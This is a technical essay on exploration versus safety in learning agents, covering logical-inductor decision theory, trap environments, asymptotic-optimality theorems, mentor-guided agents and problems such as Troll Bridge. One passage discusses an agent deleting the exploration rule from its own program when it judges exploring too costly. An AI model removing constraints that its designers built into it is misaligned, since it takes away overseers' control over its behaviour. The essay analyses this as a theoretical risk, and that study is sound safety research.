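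Lowering ε delays the catastrophe and the learning by the same factor. If the chance of a forced trial is p per round, an agent needs about k/p rounds to make k trials of a harmless action. If the action is fatal, the agent's chance of surviving that many rounds is about e^(−k), which doesn't depend on p. The enforcing trader who risked half its money each time needed ten forced trials to go from $1,000 to less than a dollar. If taking the 10 is fatal, an agent has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for the time those ten trials would take, whether ε is a thousandth or a billionth.

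Noisy outcomes make the wait longer. In Garrabrant's left-or-right game, going right wins half the time. To estimate that chance with a standard error of five percentage points, an agent needs about 100 trials. That takes about 200,000 rounds if the agent goes right with probability 0.0005, and about 100 million if the probability is one in a million.

A smaller ε also weakens the guarantee on the estimate. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem from Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, about the guesses an algorithm makes when it lacks the time to compute an answer. Kosoy's example is a car with the number plate 7614829. Someone who can't factor the number in their head can still see that it is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, and can work out that it has about a 22% chance of being prime. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time algorithm has a mean squared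 error lower than the estimator's by more than a small allowance.

The theorem concerns estimates that hold under a condition L, such as the agent's utility on the rounds when it takes 10. We start with two optimal estimators in a slightly stronger sense, in which any bias that an efficient test could detect must be small:

1. One estimates whether L holds in a given case.
2. The other estimates a quantity that equals the utility if L holds and 0 if it doesn't.

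Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an optimal estimate of utility given L, but the permitted error is now larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{P(L)}.$$

For a forced 10 with probability 0.0005, the factor is 2,000. For one in a million, it is a million.

This is an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. The theorem is also about Kosoy's estimators, not logical inductors, so it supports the argument in *Musings on Exploration* only by analogy.

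Kosoy's calibration result depends less strongly on rarity. Suppose an estimator gives probabilities between 70% and 80% to some fraction α of all cases. The share of those cases that turn out true is within √(δ/α) of that range, where δ is a small allowance. If such cases become a hundred times rarer, the possible error grows tenfold. Kosoy finds this unsurprising, since we expect good calibration only in large samples.

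### Utility counted one round at a time

Even perfect estimates might not protect the agent. Suppose we change the game so that taking 10 for the first time gives a utility of 1 in that round, and every later round gives 0 whatever the agent does. Taking 5 still gives 0.5 as long as the agent has never taken 10. The logical-inductor agent correctly estimates 1 for 10 and 0.5 for 5. It compares only the utilities for the current round, so it takes 10 immediately and ends up with a total of 1. Taking 5 every time would have given it 500 after 1,000 rounds.

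Logical-inductor decision theory gives each round a separate utility, but a permanent loss shows up only in a total over many rounds. *Musings on Exploration* objects to the whole setting for this reason, arguing that the real world contains traps and that it is unwise to set up the problem as if there were none.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer state the same restriction in their theory of bounded rationality. Their agent learns to choose the action with the highest reward in the current decision, regardless of the consequences for later ones. Hypotheses compete in an auction on every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward, and the agent follows the highest bidder. A hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth, but on round n the ith hypothesis receives an allowance of, for example, 1/(n·i²). Each hypothesis gets an infinite amount over time, while the average allowance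 given out per round tends to zero.

We can run this auction on the altered five-and-ten problem, where taking 10 gives no reward and ruins every later round. Suppose one well-funded hypothesis always recommends 5 and bids 0.5, while the third hypothesis in the list recommends 10 and falsely promises a reward of 1. If no other hypothesis outbids them, the third has saved more than 0.5 after 51 rounds, and the agent takes 10. If the false hypothesis is tenth in the list instead, saving that much takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

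Every reward after that is 0, and the agent's estimates fall towards 0 as well. The agent still meets the theory's standard of rationality, because the auction construction meets that standard for any sequence of rewards.

One possible fix is to define the utility of round n as the total reward over the next 1,000 rounds. Accurate estimates would then favour taking 5. But a bet on that total takes 1,000 rounds to settle, so the market's estimates would improve more slowly. The simple proof that LIEDT and LICDT converge to the best action would also no longer apply, because it requires utility to depend only on the current action. And the exploration rule would still override the estimates and make the agent take 10.

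*Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent that did count future losses might remove the exploration rule from its own program. Suppose the agent believes that 10 is catastrophic and expects to make 10,000 decisions. It expects a total utility of 5,000 without exploration, but only about 990 if the rule forces it to take 10 with probability 0.0005 at each decision. A commenter replied that the agent would keep the rule if exploration were useful and the agent could recognise this. But an agent that wrongly believes 10 is catastrophic would make the same calculation, so it might delete the rule when exploration would help.

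### Average loss and total risk

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than some benchmark, and aim for the average regret per round to tend to zero. The 1/t schedule does very well on this measure when mistakes are temporary. In the original five-and-ten problem, an agent that has settled on 10 and explores 5 with probability 1/t loses about 3.2 units of utility over 1,000 rounds and 6.7 over a million. If the explored action is fatal, an agent on the same schedule has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a million rounds.

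Whether a catastrophe shows up in the average loss depends on the benchmark. Suppose the agent in the altered problem takes 5 for 49 rounds and then takes 10 on round 50, after which every action is worth 0. If we compare each action only with the best one available in the situation the agent was actually in, the agent lost 0.5 on round 50 and nothing afterwards, so its average loss over 1,000 rounds is 0.0005.

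*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then follows a separate trajectory. A mentor who always took 5 would collect 500, while the agent collects 24.5, so the average loss is about 0.48. By this measure, the average loss can tend to zero only if the chance of an early catastrophe also tends to zero.

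Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure the risk directly by defining the payoff of each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. They multiply the payoffs instead of adding them, because the agent has to survive every round. Adding would give the same total, 999, to an agent with a payoff of 0.999 on each of 1,000 rounds and an agent with a payoff of 1 on 999 rounds and 0 on the other. Multiplying shows that the first agent has a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000 rounds and the second has none.

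For this problem, Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not just the average, to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The total can shrink because the agent knows T in advance and can be more cautious when T is large. If the risk on each round is 1/T, the average risk tends to zero, but the total stays at 1 and the agent's chance of surviving all T rounds tends to 1/e, or about 37%. If the risk on each round is 1/T², the total is 1/T and the chance of survival tends to 100%.

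Forced exploration could meet this stricter requirement by taking each untried action with probability 1/T² per round, where T is the number of rounds in the run. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent would then have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever trying a given action, even if that action is harmless and better than its usual choice.

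## Can any learner try everything and stay safe?

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have proved limits on how far any learner, whatever its design, can escape this trade-off between safety and learning. The only assumption is that a program could simulate the environment, using coin flips if necessary. The environment's state may be hidden, its rules may change over time, and it may contain traps.

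### Optimal in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that sounds modest. An agent may make mistakes while it learns, but it must eventually act as well as anyone could from the position it is in. At each step t, they compare two numbers. One is the agent's value, V^π, which is the discounted reward it can expect from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other is V*, the value that the best possible policy would have from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

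$$V^*_t - V^\pi_t \to 0.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n steps tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up tends to zero.

In the altered five-and-ten problem, taking 10 reduces utility to 0 forever. An agent that takes 10 on round 1 still counts as optimal, because it is compared with other policies from the same position, where every policy gets 0 and the gap is therefore zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this flaw and think it is unavoidable for learners in environments with traps.

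An agent that always takes 5 does as well as possible in the altered problem, but it fails the standard because the standard covers every computable environment. That includes the original problem, in which 10 is harmless and pays 1. The agent has the same experiences there, so it keeps taking 5 and earns 0.5 less than it could at every step.

Trying 10 once is not enough either. Lattimore and Hutter consider an environment where the action "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. Suppose an agent eventually stops taking "down" for long stretches. We can build a second environment that matches the first up to that time, but where a long enough unbroken run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never finds that reward, and its value stays at least 0.25 below the best possible. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep exploring in bursts of growing length. The weakly optimal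 agent in their paper starts a burst at step n with probability 1/n and acts randomly for about log n steps.

They also proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal under any computable discounting scheme. Randomised agents can be strongly optimal, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more.

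### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a drawback of this standard. Their one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach 1, the maximum. The environment may give the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as the agent can't expect near-maximal rewards for most of the future it cares about.

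An event, in their terms, is anything that an agent's complete history could settle, such as "the agent gets destroyed". An event is accessible infinitely often if we can find four things:

- a computable plan of action
- a situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring
- a number of steps k
- a probability ε above zero, such that following the plan for k steps from that situation causes the event with probability at least ε.

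If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible. The theorem is that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment without heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly optimal agents, which requires the recurring situation to take up a positive fraction of all steps.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destroyed" open. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything it observes or receives. It could also mean that a particular person, shown the agent's history, would be more than 90% likely to judge that the agent had been destroyed. The theorem holds under any of these definitions because it covers every event.

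An agent is "incapacitated" if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. The term is based on the idea that a capable agent in the real world could normally destroy itself, so one that can't must have lost a great deal of ability. Cohen and colleagues note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital this capacity. But an agent could meet the formal condition while losing very little ability, for example if someone permanently fenced off the only cliff in its world. The theorem therefore allows a harmless outcome, but only if every recognisable route to destruction closes permanently.

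The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose that, in some recurring situation, the agent takes a certain action exactly three times and never again. We can build a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent takes the action a fourth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent never does so, and its experience is the same in both environments. Whenever the situation recurs in the new environment, the best policy takes the action and has a value of 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's value below 1 by some fixed margin. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the new environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is.

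The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of trials, and an induction extends it to plans of several steps. So if destruction stays accessible, the agent infinitely often follows a plan that has at least probability ε of causing it. The agent's chance of surviving j separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^j, which tends to zero. The theorem does not bound how long those attempts might take.

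Leike, Lattimore and colleagues had already remarked in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. One of the people who proved the later theorem had run into the problem as a child, when he wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly and was bothered that he could never safely find out.

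The agent has to succeed in every computable environment, so the hidden treasure can be as improbable as we like. A commenter on Cohen's post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow and can do well without trying everything. Cohen agreed that a good policy exists for the true environment, but replied that an agent with more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

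### How ergodicity hides the problem

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this conclusion by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Cohen and colleagues call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 by following some policy, so that it can undo every mistake. But Leike and colleagues reserve the word for environments that return to their starting state whatever the agent does.

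To see what the assumption does, suppose that taking 10 shuts the agent down for 100 rounds instead of forever. The agent then loses 50 units of utility each time it is forced to take 10. If it normally takes 5 and explores with probability 1/t, it takes 10 about 13 times in a million rounds and loses at most about 670 units out of a possible 500,000. The average loss is tiny and keeps shrinking. The same is true for any finite recovery time, given enough rounds, but not if the agent never recovers.

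General results have the same weakness. Leike and colleagues cite a known lower limit on worst-case regret over T rounds, which grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{DSAT},$$

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and D, the diameter, is the longest time the agent might need to get from one state to another by the quickest route. Making recovery 100 times slower raises the limit tenfold. A trap makes D infinite, and the worst-case regret then grows in proportion to T, so the average loss need never shrink.

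Leike and colleagues replace ergodicity with a condition they call recoverability. Suppose an agent follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, as t grows, its expected value from step t onwards approaches that of an agent that followed the best policy from the start. They prove that in such environments, under mild conditions on discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's average regret also tends to zero. Without recoverability, an agent stuck in a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal while its regret grows forever.

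Cohen and colleagues compare assuming ergodicity with assuming that measurement errors follow a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real errors, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it disregards the possibility of catastrophe.

Kosoy gives a minimal example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In one environment, action A leads to a permanently good state and action B to a permanently bad one. In another, the outcomes are swapped. No agent can do well in both, since it has to choose before it has any evidence of which environment it is in.

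### Whether a trap depends on the description

Kosoy has also argued, in the comments on *Musings on Exploration*, that whether an action is a trap depends on how we divide our uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B gives 50% for each. If we treat this as a single environment with random outcomes, A is the better choice, so an agent that takes it follows the best policy and has no regret, even if it ends up in hell.

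We can also describe the same uncertainty as a set of environments without chance, one of which is the real one. If the results of A and B are independent, there are four:

| A leads to | B leads to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| heaven | heaven | 35% |
| heaven | hell | 35% |
| hell | heaven | 15% |
| hell | hell | 15% |

Someone who knew which environment was real would reach heaven 85% of the time. The agent that takes A still gets there 70% of the time, so its expected regret is now 15 percentage points, all from the third row, where A is a trap. The agent's beliefs, action and chance of hell are the same in both descriptions.

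Kosoy gives quantum randomness as a more realistic example. If a deeper theory could predict quantum events, a strategy that looks optimal to someone who thinks those events are random might look suicidal to someone who knew the theory. Kosoy concludes that we can't realistically design an agent that will almost certainly deal with every trap, but we can aim for one that acts optimally given our own beliefs.

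This removes one complaint against a cautious or unlucky agent, since doing worse than someone who knew the answer in advance is not a mistake. The conflict was unavoidable because we demanded success in every environment separately. The theorem still holds, because an asymptotically optimal agent has to meet that demand however we group the hypotheses. How we describe the situation also doesn't change whether the agent was destroyed.

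The argument does not support forced exploration. If a rule makes the agent take B once in a thousand decisions of this kind, the agent's chance of heaven falls from 70% to 69.98% under either description.

The argument also assumes that the agent already has reasonable probabilities. In Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, the agent chooses the best action according to its beliefs, but the rich trader controls its belief about 10. Even with a good prior, the best policy may be too hard to compute. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, once an environment may contain traps, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. This holds even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

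### Agents that stop exploring

An agent that acts optimally on its beliefs may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example where action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a prior probability of one half to the reward always being 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

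Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. It now assigns a probability of 102/103 that action 1 will never give a reward, so another trial is worth at most about 0.455, and the agent sticks to action 0. If action 1 begins to give rewards at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could have had from then on. The agent is not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent that faces real danger to stop exploring.

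In a comment on Cohen's post, Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't just recommend this kind of Bayesian optimality. Cohen answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. A Bayesian agent chooses a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to choose the right one. Cohen saw no reason to refuse help from a trusted person who can guide the agent towards situations where the trade-off is milder.

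### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee to use such help. When Mentee isn't exploring, it takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward according to its beliefs. When it explores, it hands the choice of action to a mentor. The probability of doing this is

$$\beta = \sum_{m\ge 1} w_m \left(q_{m,0} + q_{m,1} + \dots + q_{m,m-1}\right), \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},$$

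where q_{m,k} is ηG_{m,k}/m or 1, whichever is smaller.

G_{m,k} is the amount Mentee expected, k steps ago, to learn about the environment and the mentor from m steps under the mentor's control. Before step m − 1, the sum uses only the estimates that exist so far. The constant η sets how readily Mentee defers to the mentor. Each weight w_m applies to m terms, and the weights across all terms add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. Including recent estimates as well as the current one gives Mentee a chance of deferring for m steps in a row, which isolated requests might not achieve.

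They proved two results for agents whose discounting gives them a bounded horizon. The first is that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would have to keep learning a fixed amount, but its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn. The second is that Mentee's value is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would notice if its own policy earned less.

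The experiment used a 10 × 10 grid. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. An agent that stepped blindly into five new cells would have about a 33% chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

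Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than its mentor and three exploring agents, including Inq. The exploring agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps, with a reported margin of 2.5 percentage points. So a mentor doesn't have to be good at the task if it knows what to avoid. But the comparison favors Mentee, because only Mentee had access to a mentor that knew where the traps were. Cohen and colleagues also didn't report results for a version that defers at a fixed rate, so we can't tell how much Mentee's more elaborate deferral formula contributed.

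Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the agent as a whole has no safety guarantee. When it acts on its own estimates, it can still generalise badly and enter a trap.

### What carries over to logical inductors

A deterministic logical-inductor agent can't satisfy the theorem's main premise. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable, deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal. Given any such agent, we can build an environment that simulates it and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the agent is about to take. The agent gets 0 forever, although another policy would get 1. Exploring by price thresholds doesn't help, because the environment can compute the prices too. The proof doesn't apply to agents that use real coin flips, but Lattimore and Hutter didn't know whether these would let a computable agent be weakly asymptotically optimal.

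A logical-inductor agent with forced exploration still runs the risk of an asymptotically optimal agent, without having its guarantee. In the theorem, optimality matters only because it makes the agent try everything. A fixed ε does that directly for single actions, so the No Heaven assumption is unnecessary.

Plans of several steps are different. Suppose a catastrophe requires two forced 10s in a row, and the agent explores 10 with independent probability 1/t from round 2. The expected number of such pairs over all time is

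$$\sum_{t=2}^{\infty}\frac{1}{t(t+1)}=\frac12,$$

so there is at least an even chance that it never happens. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try the pair infinitely often.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. But a logical-inductor agent that knows the program running its environment may be able to prove what choosing 10 does. If so, it could rule out the copied environment, which gives the maximum reward after one more trial, because that environment would contradict what the agent has proved.

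A safe scheme has to give up at least one of the premises that lead to disaster:

- **Success in every computable environment.** The agent could aim to do well according to its beliefs, or in a narrower class of environments. It then needs some basis for its beliefs about actions it has never taken.
- **Matching the best possible policy.** Mentee only tries to match its mentor. In another approach, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls Expanding Safety Envelope, the agent starts with actions it knows are safe and uses them to discover others. Its benchmark is the best policy limited to actions it can discover this way.
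- **Learning only from its own trials.** Proofs can be evidence about an untaken action, and so can the results of running other programs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats running most programs as free of irreversible harm.
- **Exploring without regard to risk.** Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, suggested exploring only where the agent's model is uncertain about the reward but confident that no lasting harm will follow. Shah's example was trying a new food that might taste bad but almost certainly isn't poisonous.
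- **Permanent access to destruction.** Someone else could keep the worst dangers out of reach while the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

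## Do forced actions show what a deliberate action would do?

Exploration gives an agent a record of what happened when it took each action unexpectedly, and the agent uses that record to choose its normal behaviour. This is sound if the outcome depends only on the action. It can fail if someone can predict the agent, because the predictor responds to the agent's normal behaviour and may not foresee a rare exploratory action.

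Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code, wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if nobody could catch them. If exploration makes the agent steal once in a while, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. Suppose a shift pays 1 and the goods are worth 20. The agent's record then shows 21 for a shift with a theft and 1 for an honest shift. But if the agent acts on this record and steals routinely, the interviewer won't hire it and it gets nothing.

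The predictor can be ordinary people who learn how an agent behaves. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the trial favours careful driving. Once a whole fleet drives carefully every day, however, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys then take much longer than they did on the trial's careful days, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

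### When the prediction follows the habit

Garrabrant turned the five-and-ten problem into a precise example. The agent still chooses between 5 and 10, but most of its utility now depends on how likely the market thought it was to take 5:

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\cdot\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5)}{1000}.$$

An agent that always takes 5 gets (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105 per round if the market predicts it will take 5. An agent that always takes 10 gets about 0.01. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it predicts will pass up a small extra prize. Here the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor.

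Suppose the agent follows the threshold rule with ε = 0.01, so the market never stays more than about 99% sure of either action.

| Agent's usual action | Utility when it takes 5 | Utility when it takes 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Taking 10 yields 0.005 more utility than taking 5 on the same round, whatever the agent usually does. The market can't predict which rounds are for exploration, so a forced 10 doesn't lower the price of "the agent takes 5". An agent that starts out taking 5 therefore finds that its occasional 10s do better, and switches to taking 10. Market prices then adjust to the new habit, and the agent's average utility falls by about 90%.

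The agent never has a false belief, since 10 is worth 0.005 more given the day's price. Forced trials show the effect of one exception to a habit, but the agent needs to know the effect of changing the habit. LIEDT and LICDT both end up taking 10. The proof that they converge to the best action doesn't cover this problem.

A stronger predictor would make the trials informative. If it could predict every exploration round, taking 5 in such a round would yield 0.105 and taking 10 would yield 0.01, so the agent would learn to take 5. The agent still couldn't predict its own exploration, so the reasons for making it unpredictable would hold.

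Garrabrant describes the same failure in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If they start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't expect a random defection, so the agent gains from defecting and learns to do it. The opponent gradually learns to predict defection and defects too. The agent still treats the opponent's prediction as independent of its own choice, so it never learns that its habit of defecting caused the opponent to defect.

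### What exploring learners can settle on

Bell and colleagues studied learners that keep a running estimate of the value of each action. They proved that if such a learner increasingly picks the action with the best estimate, and its estimates become accurate for every action, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable. A ratifiable policy takes only actions that have the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy.

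In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box is worth 10p on average and taking two is worth 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

$$p\cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But taking two boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy always takes two boxes and earns 5.

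Accurate estimates for every action normally require endless exploration. Bell and colleagues also considered learners whose estimates become accurate only for the actions they keep taking, and found that these learners can settle on taking one box. For example, an agent that wrongly believes taking two boxes is worth nothing could take one box forever and earn 10 each time. Forced exploration would correct that belief but halve the agent's earnings.

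Some problems keep an exploring agent from settling on an action. In Death in Damascus, a traveller tries to avoid Death by choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death predicts how likely the traveller is to go to each. Meeting Death is worth 0 and escaping is worth 10. If the agent stays in Damascus 99% of the time and explores Aleppo 1% of the time, Damascus is worth 0.1 and Aleppo 9.9. The agent therefore moves to Aleppo, Death's prediction shifts to Aleppo too, and Damascus becomes the better choice. Choosing each city half the time would earn 5, but an agent that always favours the action with the higher estimate never does this.

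### Refusing blackmail for a bad reason

Forced exploration can also lead to good behaviour by accident. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) discusses XOR blackmail, a problem in which a blackmailer can predict both the agent's behaviour and a rare disaster that may strike the agent. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster is about to happen, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Paying does not affect the chance of disaster, so the agent should have a policy of refusing.

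Suppose the disaster causes a loss of 2, the letter's sender demands 1, and the disaster happens on one round in 100,000. An agent that always refuses loses 0.00002 per round on average. An agent that always pays receives a letter on almost every round, so it loses about 1 per round.

Exploration makes paying look better. Whenever the agent receives a letter, the disaster follows if it refuses to pay and does not if it pays. In its record, it therefore loses 1 when it pays and 2 when it refuses. LICDT, which uses the sentence rule, learns to pay.

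Under the probabilistic chicken rule with ε = 0.01, by contrast, an agent that is more than 99% sure it will pay has to refuse. Disasters are so rare that if the agent were willing to pay on half of all rounds, nearly every letter would arrive on one of those rounds. The agent would learn that receiving a letter almost always means it will pay, so its confidence would rise above 99% and the rule would make it refuse.

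The two effects balance when the agent is willing to pay on about one round in 1,000. Over 100,000 rounds, it then receives about 100 letters. It pays in response to 99% of them, and the remaining one comes before a disaster. On almost all the remaining rounds, the blackmailer predicts a refusal and sends nothing. The agent loses very little, but it refuses only because it is too sure that it would pay, and it still expects refusing to cost more than paying.

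This protection depends on the disaster being much rarer than exploration. If the disaster happened on one round in 100 and the agent were willing to pay on half of all rounds, it would pay in response to 99% of the letters it received. These payments alone would cost it about 0.5 per round.

The same rule does harm in a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. The predictor puts a large prize in the box only if the agent, on seeing it full, would leave a small extra prize behind. Every time the agent sees a full box, it leaves the extra prize, so it grows more certain that it will do so again. Once it is more than 99% certain, the rule makes it take both prizes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only a limited number of times, and the box is empty on every round after that.

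### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, the environment reacts directly to the agent's reason for acting. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, an agent gets a utility of 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing a bridge. But if the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the agent follows the sentence rule with ε = 0.01 and starts out believing that crossing is worth less than 0.5. It crosses only as exploration, on 0.5% of rounds. Each of these crossings ends in an explosion, so the market's estimate for crossing falls to 0. In the original five-and-ten problem, exploration bankrupted the trader behind the false belief, but here a trader who bets against crossing makes money. The agent averages 0.4975 per round, but would have averaged 0.9925 if it had deliberately crossed on every round when it wasn't exploring.

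LIEDT can avoid this if its initial estimate is high enough. Its deliberate crossings outnumber its exploratory ones by 198 to 1, so its estimate stays at about 0.995 and it keeps crossing. LICDT counts only its exploratory crossings, all of which fail, so it learns not to cross, regardless of its initial estimate.

If the explosion were permanent, an agent that explored at this rate would be destroyed after 200 rounds on average, while one that always crossed deliberately would be safe forever.

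### A proof that crossing is bad

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that even an agent with good initial estimates will eventually refuse to cross. The argument relies on Löb's theorem. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then by this theorem it can also prove P.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses on this round, it gets 0", for some late round. The agent can reason as follows:

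1. Suppose the agent has found a proof of P.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. Then either it estimated that crossing was better than staying, or it was exploring.
3. A well-developed market respects proofs, so its estimate for crossing is near 0, which is less than the 0.5 for staying. The agent must therefore have been exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores, so the agent gets 0.

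A proof of P would therefore make P true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P without assuming anything, and from then on it crosses only when it explores. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski notes that this is frustrating because the agent might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, and then find the proof and stop.

The argument is less secure for logical inductors than for simpler agents. The 2017 post gives only a proof sketch that Demski had not checked in detail, and the 2019 post omits the proof. A commenter on the 2017 post doubted the result and suggested testing it on a market where a trader with 90% of the money wants to cross. Demski replied that the trader would lose its money immediately if the market becomes certain of a sentence as soon as somebody proves it. A market that accepts proofs more gradually might behave differently, though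 Demski thought this unlikely.

Using an earlier state of the market to make the decision only delays the problem. As long as that state also develops over time, it eventually includes the proof.

### Eisenstat's version without exploration

The original problem needs neither a troll nor any exploration. Eisenstat, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015), defined an agent that chooses by searching for proofs. In terms of the bridge, its utility is

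$$U = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if it crosses and Peano arithmetic is consistent} \\ 0 & \text{if it crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent} \\ 5 & \text{if it stays.} \end{cases}$$

The agent crosses if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. Eisenstat showed that Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 0:

1. Add to Peano arithmetic the assumption that the agent crosses and doesn't get 0, and call the larger system T.
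2. According to T, Peano arithmetic is consistent, since otherwise the agent would have got 0.
3. The agent crossed, so it found a proof that crossing yields 10. Peano arithmetic can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent crosses and gets 10.
4. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent and proves this, it can't refute the assumption we added. T is therefore consistent.
5. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that.

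T is therefore inconsistent, so Peano arithmetic refutes the added assumption and proves that if the agent crosses, it gets 0. The agent therefore stays. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost everyone believes, the bridge would have held.

The agent's refusal to cross is understandable, because a consistent system like this can't prove its own consistency and so can't guarantee that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would collapse seems wrong. Eisenstat traces this certainty to step 3, which reasons backwards from the crossing to its cause. A falling barometer needle is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Similarly, a crossing would be evidence about the agent's proof search, but choosing to cross doesn't change what is provable.

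Eisenstat was arguing against Garrabrant's conjecture about how to identify the real consequences of an untaken action. The conjecture held, roughly, that B is a real consequence of A if B has a much shorter proof from A than not-B does. We can test this by limiting the agent's search to proofs of up to length n. The length of the proof that crossing yields 0 then grows only in proportion to log n, while any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than n. The conjecture therefore wrongly identifies 0 as the real consequence of crossing.

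### Is the test fair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test, because a similar troll could defeat almost any method of learning by experiment. If an algorithm explores at random, the troll can punish the random choices. If it gives untried actions a bonus for the information they would provide, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever that bonus is large. A person would also be vulnerable to a troll that punished them for thinking of trying something unusual just to see what happens.

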